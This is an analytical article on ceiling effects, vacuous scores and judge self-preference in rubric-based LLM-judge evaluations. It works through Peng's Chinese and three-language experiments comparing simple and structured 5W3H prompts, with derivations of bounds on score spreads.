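# Ceiling effects and score inflation when language models answer prompts without stated constraints

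## How rubric scores work and why they crowd at the top

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. To find out whether one way of writing prompts works better than another, researchers have to grade many replies, often essays, plans or reports with no single right answer. Human graders are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a second language model, called an LLM judge, grade the replies using a rubric, which lists criteria and gives a scale for each, commonly 1 to 5.

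The method becomes less reliable when prompts differ in how much they ask for. Answers to a short, open request often score near the top of the scale, which can reflect two different problems. A ceiling effect hides differences between answers because many scores are at or near the maximum. Score inflation means that answers score higher than their quality warrants. The two look much the same in a table of averages, but only score inflation readily makes the worse condition look better.

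### From a rubric to a score

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical judge prompt. The prompt first tells the judge to write feedback based strictly on the rubric, then give a whole-number score from 1 to 5. Next come the original request and the answer to be scored. A reference answer, representing a score of 5, may follow. The prompt ends with the rubric, which gives one criterion and describes what earns each score.

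A rubric score depends partly on details that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which the rubric describes its levels. Li and colleagues shuffled the descriptions of the five levels and kept the answers fixed. On one set of chat questions, the rank correlation between scores from the small model Qwen3-8B and reference scores from GPT-4.1, a stronger model, fell from 0.66 to 0.51. On the same questions, DeepSeek-V3's correlation with the reference scores rose from 0.43 to 0.51. Most of the other shifts were a few hundredths in either direction.

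When a rubric has several criteria, the experimenter usually combines the marks. In *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Peng (2026) had a judge rate each answer on task completion, structure, specificity, adherence to constraints and overall quality, and took the plain average of the five as a composite score. Other schemes add the marks. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for German legal reasoning, gives the judge a reference solution, adds the judge's marks on the separate dimensions for a total of at most 100 points, and converts that total to the 0 to 18 scale of German law schools.

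The five scores in a composite may not be independent measurements. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that a common impression of the essay influences all the marks given in a single call (a halo effect), and that using a separate call for each dimension halved this effect. The audit presents this result as exploratory. Its finding on severity is firmer. Two judges that tracked human scores equally well could still differ by up to 219 points out of 1000 on the same essays. Averaging repeated calls made a judge's score more stable but no more accurate.

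So a composite of 4.6 means little by itself. In most experiments, researchers hope that a difference between two composites from the same judge means more.

### What a comparison of prompts assumes

An experiment on prompting varies only the form of the request, called the condition, and keeps the tasks, the answering models and the judge fixed. If answers average 4.3 under one condition and 4.6 under another, the experimenter attributes the 0.3 difference to the prompt. A uniformly harsh judge lowers both averages equally and leaves the difference unchanged, but an error that depends on the condition remains in the difference.

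Suppose the owner of a bicycle shop asks a model to "write a report on the market for electric bicycles". This prompt is unconstrained because it gives the task but few or no requirements on audience, method, length or tone. (Constrained decoding, a technique that restricts which words a model can output, is unrelated.) The model returns a clear, well-organised report for investors, with growth forecasts and company valuations. But the owner wanted to know which bicycles to stock before spring. A structured prompt would have included this purpose, under headings such as purpose, audience and length.

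The report covers the right market, is complete and is well written, so a judge using general criteria could fairly give it 5 for structure and 5 for task completion. But it fails on intent alignment, which is how well an answer matches what the user wanted, whether or not the prompt said it. Peng added a sixth criterion for this, goal alignment, scored from 1 to 5. An answer gets a 5 only if its audience, purpose, depth and format all match, a 3 if it does the task but heads in the wrong direction, and a 1 if it is irrelevant or misses the purpose completely. The investors' report would deserve about a 3.

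Whether the report gets a 3 depends on what information the judge has. To mark the report down, the judge needs a reference specification, which is a statement of what was wanted, to compare it with. The structured prompt contains one. The short prompt doesn't mention a shop, so the judge has to guess, and after reading a polished report for investors, it may well guess that the user was an investor.

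Work on exam grading gives some independent reason to worry about this. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that small, cheap judges score exam answers much as expensive ones do, as long as they have the rubric. Without it, scores inflate and judges agree less. Nearly all of the rubric's effect comes from the official answer it contains, which plays roughly the same role for an exam question as a reference specification does for the bicycle report.

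Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Evaluator* that judges benefit only a little from highly detailed grading instructions. Perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model, sometimes agreed better with human judgements than a prompted judge did, especially on textual quality. These results and the previous one can both hold if judges gain from being told what the right answer contains but little from longer descriptions of good writing. That explanation is plausible, though neither study establishes it. It would also mean that a judge without a reference scores general quality instead, which is where the investors' report does well.

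The rubric has to stay the same across conditions too. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a probe trained on rubric text alone could predict judges' scores better than chance. This association does not show that the wording caused the scores, but it is reason enough to distrust a comparison between conditions with differently worded criteria.

### A ceiling shrinks a difference, unequal inflation can reverse it

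Scores crowd at the top for both human raters and LLM judges. In *Ceiling Effects in Satisfaction-Based Survey Items*, a study of trainee science teachers in Indonesia, about half of the respondents chose the maximum on questions about their satisfaction with teaching, well above the 15% commonly used as a rule of thumb for a ceiling effect. The LLM judge in *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025) scored every system near the maximum on several criteria.

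Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, describe the ceiling as a cap on a hidden true score. The observed score equals the true score unless the true score is above the cap, in which case the observed score is the cap. Treating capped scores as true scores underestimates both the average and the variance.

A worked case shows by how much. Let the quality of answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, with mean 5.0 under condition A and 5.5 under condition B, and let the scale stop at 5. (For simplicity, scores can take any value below the cap.) The true difference is 0.5. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average amount lost below a cap c is

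(c − μ)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (c − μ)/σ,

φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ is the share of the curve below z. For A, z is 0 and the formula gives 0.40. For B, z is −0.5 and it gives 0.352 − 0.5 × 0.309, or about 0.20. The observed means are therefore about 4.60 and 4.80, and a difference of 0.5 shows as 0.2. Half of A's answers score exactly 5, and so do 69% of B's.

Headroom is the distance between a mean score and the top of the scale, here 0.40 for A and 0.20 for B. The spread shrinks with the headroom, and the standard deviations fall from 1 to about 0.58 for A and 0.41 for B. Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the pooled standard deviation, therefore falls from 0.5 to about 0.4, a smaller drop than in the raw difference.

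B still has the higher mean, and always will when the spreads are equal. B's distribution is A's moved up by half a point, so each answer in A can be paired with one in B that is half a point better. Capping the scores or rounding them to whole numbers can make a pair equal but cannot reverse its order. Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022) discuss the general property, stochastic dominance, in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*. It holds when, at every level of the scale, the share of scores at or below that level is no larger in the better condition. The means then keep the same order. They recommend checking for stochastic dominance before comparing means.

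Unequal spreads can reverse the order of the observed means. Give A a standard deviation of 0.5 and B one of 1.5, with the same true means as before. A's observed mean is now 4.80 and B's is 4.62. B's excellent answers are capped at 5 while its poor ones count in full, so the better condition gets the lower mean. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, demonstrated a similar reversal, in which average ratings put two groups in the wrong order. They also found that averaging several ratings does not solve the problem, so composite scores can have it too.

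Inflation can distort a comparison even without a cap or unequal spreads. Suppose the true averages are 4.0 for the short prompt and 4.3 for the structured one, but the judge adds half a point to every answer to the short prompt. It may do this because it assumes a purpose that happens to suit the answer, or because it awards a vacuous score, which is full marks on a criterion that had nothing to apply to. The short prompt then scores higher, at 4.5 against 4.3. If the judge had added half a point to both conditions, the difference of 0.3 would have remained.

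Near the top of the scale, even equal inflation shrinks the visible difference between conditions. In the first worked case, adding half a point to both conditions raises the hidden means to 5.5 and 6.0 and the observed means to 4.80 and 4.92, and reduces the visible difference from 0.20 to 0.11.

If a detailed prompt really did better than a vague one but scored lower, and the hidden spreads are similar, a ceiling alone cannot explain the result. Something else must have raised the vague prompt's score or lowered the detailed prompt's. Or the vague prompt may really have done better. A score of 5 is also not always a capped score. Wang and Li distinguish ceilings from cases in which the top value is the true value. If a request is so simple that many answers satisfy it fully, a row of 5s may be accurate.

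### Why high averages force agreement

Researchers also compare cross-model spread, the standard deviation of different models' scores on the same task under the same condition. A small spread is easily mistaken for consistency. *Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?* (2026), a follow-up to Peng's first experiment, claims that unstructured prompts inflate both composite scores and the apparent consistency between models. Some of that apparent consistency would follow from arithmetic, because scores near the maximum have little room to differ.

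Take single scores first. Every score x on a 1 to 5 scale satisfies (5 − x)(x − 1) ≥ 0, because neither bracket can be negative. Multiplied out, this gives x² ≤ 6x − 5. Averaging over all the scores, whose mean is m, puts the mean of the squares at 6m − 5 or less. The variance is the mean of the squares minus m², so it is at most 6m − 5 − m², which factors into (5 − m)(m − 1). The standard deviation is at most the square root of that:

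SD ≤ √((5 − m)(m − 1)).

The standard deviation reaches this limit only if every score is a 1 or a 5. Nineteen 5s and a single 1 have a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 0.87, the largest possible at that mean. A more likely set with the same mean, sixteen 5s and four 4s, has a standard deviation of 0.40. Fünderich, Beinhauer and Renkewitz (2025), in *Under my umbrella*, derive the same upper limit for rating scales in general. They also derive a lower limit, which exists because whole-number scores cannot all be equal when their mean is not a whole number. At a mean of 4.8 the lower limit is 0.40, so any set of whole-number scores with that mean has a standard deviation between 0.40 and 0.87.

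With only a few scores, such as one from each of three models, a second limit bites harder. Let k scores have mean m and cap M, and write each score's shortfall from the cap as d. No shortfall is negative, and together they add up to k(M − m). The sum of their squares cannot exceed the square of their sum, k²(M − m)². Subtracting k(M − m)² gives the sum of squared deviations from the mean, which is therefore at most k(k − 1)(M − m)². The sample variance divides this sum by k − 1, and so

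sample SD ≤ (M − m)√k.

For a given mean near the top of the scale, the standard deviation is largest when one score accounts for the entire shortfall. For example, three models that score 5, 5 and 4.4 have a mean of 4.8, which is 0.2 below the maximum, and a sample standard deviation of 0.2 × √3, or about 0.35.

| Mean score | Headroom | Largest SD of single scores | Largest sample SD across three models |
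|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.32 | 0.87 |
| 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| 4.9 | 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When scores have a maximum, they can differ only if some fall below it, so a mean close to the maximum leaves little room for variation. If the maximum is 5 and the mean is 5, every score is 5, and the models tie even if one of them wrote a far better answer than the others.

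Raw spreads are therefore poor evidence about agreement when the means differ. Suppose three models score 5.0, 4.8 and 4.6 under a short prompt, and 4.5, 4.0 and 3.5 under a structured one. The short prompt's sample standard deviation is 58% of the largest possible at its mean of 4.8, while the structured prompt's is 29% of the largest possible at its mean of 4.0, even though the raw values of 0.2 and 0.5 make the models seem more alike under the short prompt.

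*Inequality Measurement for Bounded Variables* proposes this sort of correction, comparing the observed spread with the maximum possible at the same mean. O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, describes an agreement index whose maximum comes from a formula like the first limit, adjusted for the number of raters, and warns against taking the index at face value beyond certain extreme means. For three raters on a 1 to 5 scale, the upper cutoff is 3.67, the mean of 5, 5 and 1. Above that mean, no rater can have given a 1, so the second limit applies. Rescaling the spread also cannot recover quality differences that the cap has already removed.

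## The Chinese experiment: full marks for obeying constraints that were never given

Peng, a computer scientist at Huizhou University in China, published his first experiment on structured prompts in March 2026. He used 60 writing tasks in Chinese, 20 each from business, technology and travel, and wrote each task as a prompt in three forms. He gave every prompt to DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Max and Kimi, all from Chinese companies, which produced 540 answers, 180 for each form. DeepSeek-V3 then graded all the answers, including its own.

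The structured prompts follow a scheme called 5W3H, which extends the questions journalists ask. It has eight headings:

- What: the task, and what counts as success
- Why: goals and limits
- Who: the role the model should play, and the audience
- When: timing
- Where: the setting or platform
- How to do: method and steps
- How much: quantities, such as length
- How feel: tone and reading level

In one of the business tasks, condition A, the simple prompt, was a single sentence asking for an analysis of competition in China's market for new energy vehicles. Condition C, the structured prompt, asked the model to write as a senior car-industry analyst for executives making strategic decisions. It limited the report to China and 2024 data and ruled out investment advice. It also asked for the market shares of the top five brands, an analysis using Porter's Five Forces (a standard framework for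 describing competition), projections for three to five years, and about 2,000 words with tables. Condition B supplied a similar specification as raw JSON, a format of labelled fields that programs use to exchange data. Peng simplified B's content by hand, and the sample B prompt leaves out the limit to 2024 data, so B and C differ in more than format.

The conditions also differed in temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Peng (2026), in *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer*, notes that the earlier simple prompts ran at temperature 0.7 and the others at 0. Any difference between A and C therefore combines the effects of the prompt and the extra randomness.

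### A perfect score with no spread

The simple prompt had the highest composite score, 4.838, compared with 4.527 for the structured prompt and 4.000 for raw JSON. It also scored higher than the structured prompt on all five criteria. The last two columns here are calculated from Peng's means.

| Criterion | A, mean (SD) | C, mean (SD) | A's lead | Share of the composite lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
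| Task completion | 4.983 (0.128) | 4.644 (0.545) | 0.339 | 22% |
| Structure | 4.994 (0.075) | 4.972 (0.165) | 0.022 | 1% |
| Specificity | 4.311 (0.591) | 4.017 (0.835) | 0.294 | 19% |
| Constraint adherence | 5.000 (0.000) | 4.467 (0.688) | 0.533 | 34% |
| Overall quality | 4.900 (0.301) | 4.533 (0.573) | 0.367 | 24% |
| Composite | 4.838 | 4.527 | 0.311 | 100% |

All 180 answers to the simple prompts scored 5 on constraint adherence. Peng argues that this score is vacuous because the simple prompts set no constraints for an answer to break. The structured prompts set many constraints, and their answers lost marks for missing some. He calls this constraint scoring asymmetry, and calls the conclusion that simple prompts do better "spurious".

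He is clearly right that the score is meaningless for the car-market prompt, but other simple prompts may have stated some constraints. *Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?*, which reuses these Chinese answers in a larger experiment, gives an example of a simple prompt that asks for a five-day Tokyo guide with major attractions, budget information and transport tips. An answer could fail that request by leaving out the budget, so a 5 for constraint adherence would mean something, although any current model should earn it easily.

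### How much of the lead this explains

Peng writes that removing constraint adherence from the composite reduces the gap between A and C "substantially". His table supports something weaker. Constraint adherence supplies about a third of A's lead, but dropping it also raises the weight of each remaining criterion from a fifth to a quarter. The lead on those four criteria is

(0.339 + 0.022 + 0.294 + 0.367) / 4 ≈ 0.256.

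A's average falls from 4.838 to 4.797 and C's rises from 4.527 to 4.542, so the gap shrinks by 18%, from 0.311 to 0.256. Most of A's lead must have another source, and Peng acknowledges that A stays ahead on the remaining criteria.

Each condition has 900 scores (180 answers on five criteria), and Peng's means imply that A's answers fell short of the maximum by 146 points in total and C's by 426. Of the 280 extra points that C lost, 96 were for constraint adherence. Specificity accounts for 124 of A's 146 lost points. On the other four criteria, A's answers lost 22 points across 720 scores: 18 for overall quality, 3 for task completion, 1 for structure and none for constraint adherence.

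That is a severe ceiling effect, since four of the five criteria barely separate one answer to a simple prompt from another. But a ceiling doesn't easily explain A's lead. If A's and C's hidden scores were similarly spread out, the ceiling would have made A's lead look too small. It could have put A ahead if C's hidden scores were more spread out, as in the earlier worked case, and this remains possible because C's observed spreads are larger.

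Peng suggests that the judge may score shorter, more polished answers higher than ones dense with required content. His argument about constraint adherence may also apply to task completion, which the judge scored by whether the answer fully accomplished the stated task. The structured prompts state a much bigger task, so a missing table could lower an answer's scores for task completion and overall quality as well as for constraint adherence. The structured prompts may also have produced worse answers, because quality can drop when a model has to follow many instructions at once.

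The specificity scores count somewhat against the bigger-task explanation. Specificity measures whether claims are concrete and based on evidence, which a judge can assess without a list of requirements, and A still scores 0.294 higher. A judge can also assess structure without such a list, and the two conditions score almost the same on it, but both scores are so close to 5 that a real difference might not show.

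A's whole lead could disappear if the judge checked its answers against C's constraints. The composites would tie if A then scored about 3.45 for constraint adherence. That score is plausible, since the raw JSON answers averaged 3.139 on the same criterion and their prompts did contain constraints. But this would replace A's vacuous score with a new measurement, which Peng did not make. Removing the vacuous score leaves A well ahead.

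Some grading software can avoid this problem by letting the judge skip a criterion. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) describe a framework in which a judge can answer that it cannot assess a criterion, and a "skip" option then leaves that criterion out of the score. They designed this for answers that give too little information to judge, but it would also suit a criterion with nothing to apply to. Skipping alone would not make Peng's composites comparable. If A skipped constraint adherence and C did not, A would average 4.797 over four criteria and C 4.527 over five, and the gap of 0.270 would be between averages of different sets of criteria. It is cleaner to drop the criterion from both conditions, so that both averages cover the same four.

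### Goal alignment puts the structured prompt ahead

Peng's remedy was the separate goal alignment score. Between the levels described earlier, an answer scores 4 if it achieves the main goals with minor gaps, and 2 if it is so generic that the user would need three or more follow-up prompts. The judge explains each score in one or two sentences.

C scores highest on this measure, with 4.606 against 4.344 for A and 4.094 for B. Its lead over A is fairly small, with a Cohen's d of 0.37. Peng first reported a p-value of 0.006 for this difference, while *Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?* gives 0.013 for the same scores with a two-tailed test, which counts differences in either direction. The first value is about half the second, as a one-tailed test would produce. The two-tailed analysis uses the Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of scores and treats all 180 answers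 in a condition as independent. The answers are not independent, because three models answered each task. The same tasks also appear in every condition, so a paired comparison would fit the design better.

The average also hides large differences between kinds of task:

| Domain | Composite, A | Composite, C | Goal alignment, A | Goal alignment, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 4.777 | 4.370 | 3.817 | 4.500 |
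| Technical | 4.880 | 4.647 | 4.417 | 4.783 |
| Travel | 4.857 | 4.563 | 4.800 | 4.533 |

In business, the structured prompt (C) scored 0.683 higher on goal alignment than the simple prompt (A), a Cohen's d of 0.895. A also had its largest lead on the composite there, at 0.407, so the two measures conflict most in business, even though they score the same answers. In travel, A did better on both measures, and C's goal alignment was 0.267 lower. A's high travel score left C only 0.2 of room to improve, but that limit cannot explain why C scored lower than A.

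Peng attributes the pattern to ambiguity. A request to analyse the market for online education could call for a few sentences or a long investment study, whereas most people who ask for a Tokyo itinerary want roughly the same thing. The explanation is plausible, but he ranked the domains by ambiguity after seeing the results and did not measure ambiguity separately.

In one of his examples, a business task on deciding penalties, the simple prompt produced a literary essay on the tension between law and morality. The structured prompt named compliance officers as the audience and asked for a decision guide with precedents, and the model wrote a three-level scale of severity with sample cases. The essay scored 2 for goal alignment and the guide scored 5, a wider gap than in overall quality, where they scored 4 and 5.

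The example also shows that the judge did not give every answer to a simple prompt a high score. It gave the essay a 2 even without a written purpose to check, and A's business average of 3.817 is far from the ceiling.

### The judge's marks for its own model

DeepSeek-V3 gave its own answers almost perfect scores for goal alignment, whatever the prompt:

| Answering model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
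| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.933 | 4.917 | 5.000 |
| Qwen-Max | 4.150 | 3.667 | 4.483 |
| Kimi | 3.950 | 3.700 | 4.333 |

Peng reads this as substantial self-preference, meaning that the judge is biased in favour of its own model. That may be right, but high scores alone don't establish it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a judge may score its own answers higher because they are better. It proposes collecting gold judgments, which stand in for an answer's actual quality, and measuring how far the judge's scores for its own answers exceed them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) makes the same objection to early tests of self-preference, because a judge compared with a much weaker model could correctly prefer its own answer every time. Peng had no gold judgments or second judge to compare the scores with.

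He also explains DeepSeek's scores in two ways. He takes its high composite on raw JSON, 4.753, as a sign that it follows instructions better than the other models, but he attributes its 4.917 for goal alignment under the same condition to bias. Both scores came from the same judge, and either explanation could account for both.

The grading template for goal alignment included the prompt and the answer but not the name of the model that wrote it. Hiding names may not stop judges from favouring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even with names hidden. Showing the names reduced the effect slightly. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues removed writing style from the test by having ten models judge selections of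 story constraints from a shared pool. Self-preference disappeared when the judges weren't told who had made each selection, but returned when a selection was labelled as the judge's own, whether or not the label was true. Both results could be explained by judges preferring prose that resembles their own. In Peng's experiment, familiar style is therefore a more likely source of bias than a recognised name, though real differences in quality are also possible.

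Without DeepSeek's answers, goal alignment averages 4.050 for A, 3.683 for B and 4.408 for C. C's lead over A grows to 0.358 and Cohen's d to 0.50. Peng concludes that self-preference had been masking the advantage of structured prompts. The result does show that DeepSeek's scores for itself did not create C's lead. But DeepSeek's answers to simple prompts already averaged 4.933, so a better prompt could add at most 0.067, which it did. Removing any model so close to the ceiling, biased or not, would have raised the average gain.

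Peng does not report the composite without DeepSeek's answers, but his other figures limit what it could be. The best model under C averaged 4.957 over 60 answers. At that mean, the limit for a few scores given in the previous section allows a standard deviation of at most 0.043 × √60, or about 0.33. Qwen-Max and Kimi had standard deviations of 0.40 and 0.53, so the best model must have been DeepSeek, and the other two averaged about 4.31 under C. DeepSeek cannot have averaged more than 5 under A, so the others averaged at least 4.76.

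For Qwen-Max and Kimi, the simple prompt leads on the composite by at least 0.44, compared with 0.311 across all three models. Leaving out the judge's own model increases both C's lead on goal alignment and A's lead on the composite, so it doesn't help settle which measure to believe.

### A guess for one condition, a document for the other

The main objection to the goal alignment result is that the judge compares A's and C's answers with different kinds of reference. Peng's instructions tell the judge to infer the most likely intent when the prompt is simple, as in A, and to check the answer against the explicit specification when the prompt is structured, as in C. The experiment has no independent statement of what the user wanted, a limitation that Peng acknowledges in this study and in the later ones.

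This means that C's lead of 0.26 mixes two effects. Write G(A, guess) for the average goal alignment of A's answers when the judge guesses the intent, and G(A, spec) for the average the same answers would get if the judge had C's specification. Then

G(C, spec) − G(A, guess) = [G(C, spec) − G(A, spec)] + [G(A, spec) − G(A, guess)].

On the right-hand side, the bracket containing G(C, spec) is the answer effect, the difference in score between the two sets of answers when both are graded against the same reference. The other bracket is the reference effect, the change in A's score when only the reference changes. Peng measured the sum of the two. If A's answers would average 3.9 against the specification, the answer effect is about 0.7 and the reference effect about −0.4, so Peng's result understates how much better C's answers fit the specification. If A's answers would average 4.5, the answer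 effect is only about 0.1.

The larger answer effect seems more likely, because models that never saw the specification would probably miss parts of it. But that would be a weak finding, since a prompt that asks for 2,000 words and a table will tend to produce an answer closer to that description. It would not show whether the user wanted those things, which is what matters to them.

Peng's explanation of the travel result depends on the same mechanism. He argues that the structured prompts added details and that the judge then marked answers down for missing minor ones, while the simple prompt's answers faced no such check. If he is right, the reference changed the travel scores and could have changed the business scores too. A detailed specification might have raised C's business scores by giving the judge a list of requirements to tick off, or lowered them by giving it more faults to find.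 In that case, the business gain can't be attributed to better answers alone.

Independent work supports the concern. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) studied 1,881 requests that left out information a good answer would depend on, such as the user's expertise or budget. They wrote this context as follow-up questions with answers, and had people and language models choose between two answers to the same request. They showed the context to no one, to the evaluators only, or to both the evaluators and the answering models. Supplying context raised agreement between evaluators by 3 to 10 percentage points, sometimes changed which model of a pair won, and led evaluators to rely less on surface features such as style.

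Peng's A resembles the arrangement in which no one has the context, and his C resembles the one in which both the model and the judge have it. Malaviya and colleagues never compare answers from these two arrangements in a single judgement, because both answers in a pair share the same context. Peng's experiment lacks the arrangement in which only the judge has the context. He could add it by grading his existing 180 answers to simple prompts against the structured specifications. That would measure the answer effect, but it wouldn't show whether the specifications describe what anyone wanted.

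This objection applies less to the comparison between B and C, because both prompts gave the judge a written specification. C scored 0.511 higher than B on goal alignment, so readable text probably worked better for these models than raw JSON, though the two prompts also differed in content, which may account for some of the gap.

Twenty users of a 5W3H platform recalled how many follow-up prompts they typically needed before and after adopting it, and the average fell from 3.33 to 1.13. This is weak evidence because the users were a convenience sample relying on memory, with no comparison group. Peng also reports a correlation of −0.67 between goal alignment and the number of follow-up prompts an answer would need. Some of that correlation comes from the rubric, which defines a score of 2 partly by the need for three or more follow-ups.

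The platform, which turns a short request into a full 5W3H prompt, belongs to Huizhou Lateni AI Technology, a company that Peng founded and runs. He therefore has a commercial interest in showing that such prompts work better. Peng discloses that he created both the format and the platform, and that no independent third party took part in any stage of the research. It is unclear who or what wrote the specifications for C. Peng describes them as manually authored, but one limitation listed in the first study is that C's quality depends on the platform's "expansion and rendering quality". In either case, no user wrote down what they wanted before Peng prepared the prompts.

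The missing reference is more serious because the inventor of the format also controlled the specifications that defined success for it. His interest does not make the scores wrong, and he published the travel loss and the simple prompt's lead on every quality criterion, along with the data and scripts.

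## The three-language experiment: high averages and small differences between models

Peng extended the experiment to English and Japanese in *Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?*, also from March 2026. He translated and adapted the same 60 tasks, used the same three answering models, and again had DeepSeek-V3 grade every answer. He also added a fourth condition, D. The study covered 2,160 answers, including the 540 Chinese answers from the first study.

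In condition D, DeepSeek-V3 expands the simple prompt before any model answers it. It puts the user's sentence under the "what" heading and fills in the other seven headings, producing a structured prompt of about 1,000 words in the same format as C. For a guide to Tokyo, such a prompt might specify first-time visitors as the readers, at least five attractions, a length of 1,200 to 1,500 words and a table of costs. Nobody reviewed or edited the expanded prompts, so the details DeepSeek-V3 added may not match what a user would want.

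| Condition | Chinese composite | Chinese goal alignment | English composite | English goal alignment | Japanese composite | Japanese goal alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, simple | 4.838 | 4.344 | 4.126 | 4.489 | 4.699 | 4.639 |
| B, raw JSON | 4.000 | 4.094 | 2.322 | 2.450 | 3.169 | 3.394 |
| C, structured | 4.527 | 4.606 | 2.899 | 4.228 | 4.170 | 4.439 |
| D, expanded by a model | 4.324 | 4.494 | 3.482 | 4.233 | 4.071 | 4.389 |

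The simple prompt has the highest composite score in all three languages, and the highest goal alignment in English and Japanese but not in Chinese. Raw JSON has the lowest score on both measures in every language.

### The claim of dual inflation

Peng argues that simple prompts inflate results in two ways, which he calls dual inflation. First, the vacuous score for constraint adherence raises the composite. Second, when a prompt sets no requirements, each model writes the kind of answer it writes well by default. The scores are then all high and close together, so the models look consistent even if they understood the request differently. He concludes that comparing structured prompts only with simple ones leads experimenters to underestimate the structured prompts.

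He calculated the spread for each task from the three models' scores and averaged it over the 60 tasks:

| Condition | Chinese composite | English composite | Japanese composite | Chinese goal alignment | English goal alignment | Japanese goal alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.160 | 0.778 | 0.290 | 0.655 | 0.481 | 0.459 |
| B | 0.743 | 0.464 | 0.792 | 0.788 | 0.504 | 0.968 |
| C | 0.452 | 0.806 | 0.802 | 0.454 | 0.496 | 0.722 |
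| D | 0.571 | 0.587 | 0.622 | 0.551 | 0.625 | 0.731 |

Peng writes that the second inflation "holds robustly across all three languages", but elsewhere he claims it only for Chinese and Japanese. His table fits the narrower claim. In English, the simple prompt's composite spread is 0.778, the second highest of the four conditions, so it isn't misleadingly low.

In his third study, Peng uses "dual inflation" differently, to mean that structured and unstructured prompts both scored high on surface qualities such as fluency, which narrowed the differences between them. That doesn't describe the English composites, where C averaged 2.899.

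### Are the simple prompt's composites too high?

In Chinese, constraint adherence accounted for about a third of A's lead over C. Peng published no scores on the separate criteria for English or Japanese, but the composite is the average of five scores between 1 and 5, so a single criterion can add at most 4/5, or 0.8, to a difference between conditions. Reaching that maximum would require every answer to score 5 on that criterion under one condition and 1 under the other.

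A leads C by 1.227 in English. At least 0.427 of this must come from the four criteria other than constraint adherence, so A's answers scored at least half a point higher on those four on average. In Japanese the lead is 0.529. Constraint adherence could account for all of that only if C's answers averaged about 2.36 on it, compared with 4.467 in Chinese. Vacuous scores may well have added to A's lead in both languages, but they cannot account for the whole English lead and probably account for only part of the Japanese one.

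The differences between languages also fit the claim poorly. Peng writes that A's composite advantage over C is larger in Chinese than in the other two languages, but his figures show that it is smallest in Chinese, at 0.311, compared with 0.529 in Japanese and 1.227 in English. A prompt without constraints still has none after translation, so the boost from vacuous scores should be about the same in each language. A's lead is largest in English even though its composite is lowest there, because C's composite fell even further.

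Travel tasks in English gave the oddest result. Answers to the simple prompt averaged 3.293 on the composite and 4.983 on goal alignment. With 20 tasks and three models, this means 59 answers scored 5 for goal alignment and one scored 4. A 5 is supposed to mean that the user could use the answer immediately, yet the same judge gave the same answers middling marks for task completion, structure and the other criteria. If it gave all of them full marks for constraint adherence, they averaged only 2.87 on the other four criteria. If they averaged more than that, the judge must have deducted marks for constraint adherence, so not all the answers got full marks by default for having no stated constraints to break.

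Either way, the English travel result has a low composite and high goal alignment, whereas an inflated result would have a high composite and low goal alignment. But a note under Peng's domain table cites it as a sign of "artificial composite inflation".

He also suggests another explanation for the low English composites, which is that the labelled headings in C and D make models treat an English prompt as a form to fill in, so that the answer serves the user's goal but loses marks for surface quality. This might be true of C, but as evidence he cites the travel result for A, whose prompts have no headings. He attributes the effect to "English-language LLMs", though the same three models wrote the answers in every language.

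The grading may also have been faulty. The composites for A's English answers have a standard deviation of 1.139, compared with 0.174 in Chinese, so some English answers must have scored very low. The published averages would fit one model averaging about 1.1 on the travel tasks and the other two about 4.4, which would give a travel mean of 3.3 and an average spread of about 1.9 on those tasks. This is only a reconstruction, and other patterns could produce the same averages. But the judge gave nearly all these answers a 5 for goal alignment, so composites close to 1 would suggest a fault in the composite grading, not in the answers.

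For example, the script might have passed the judge only the first few thousand characters of each answer. English needs many more characters than Chinese to say the same thing, so a fixed limit would remove much more of an English answer. There is no direct evidence that this happened in the second study, although in the third Peng showed the judge only the first 8,000 characters. Each model's scores on each criterion would help to show which explanation is right. A model with 1s on every criterion would suggest a fault, while 5s for constraint adherence and 3s for everything else would confirm the vacuous score. Peng has released the study's data, so others may be able to check.

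### Are the small spreads misleading?

In Chinese, the simple prompt has by far the smallest composite spread, 0.160, and its mean is only 0.162 below the maximum. By the limit derived earlier, the spread of three scores cannot exceed √3 times this headroom, or 0.281. The observed spread is 57% of that limit. The limit also holds for averages over tasks, because it is proportional to headroom.

The next table shows each composite spread divided by its largest possible value. These ratios are calculated from Peng's published averages, and he does not report them. When the mean is below 3.67, the bottom of the scale also restricts the spread, and the largest possible value levels off at 4/√3, or about 2.31. This maximum applies to B in Japanese and to B, C and D in English.

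| Condition | Chinese | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| D | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

On this measure the simple prompt is not the most consistent condition in any language. It has the highest ratio in Chinese and English and ties with C in Japanese. (The ratios assume the sample standard deviation. If Peng used the population formula instead, each would be 22% higher and their order would stay the same.)

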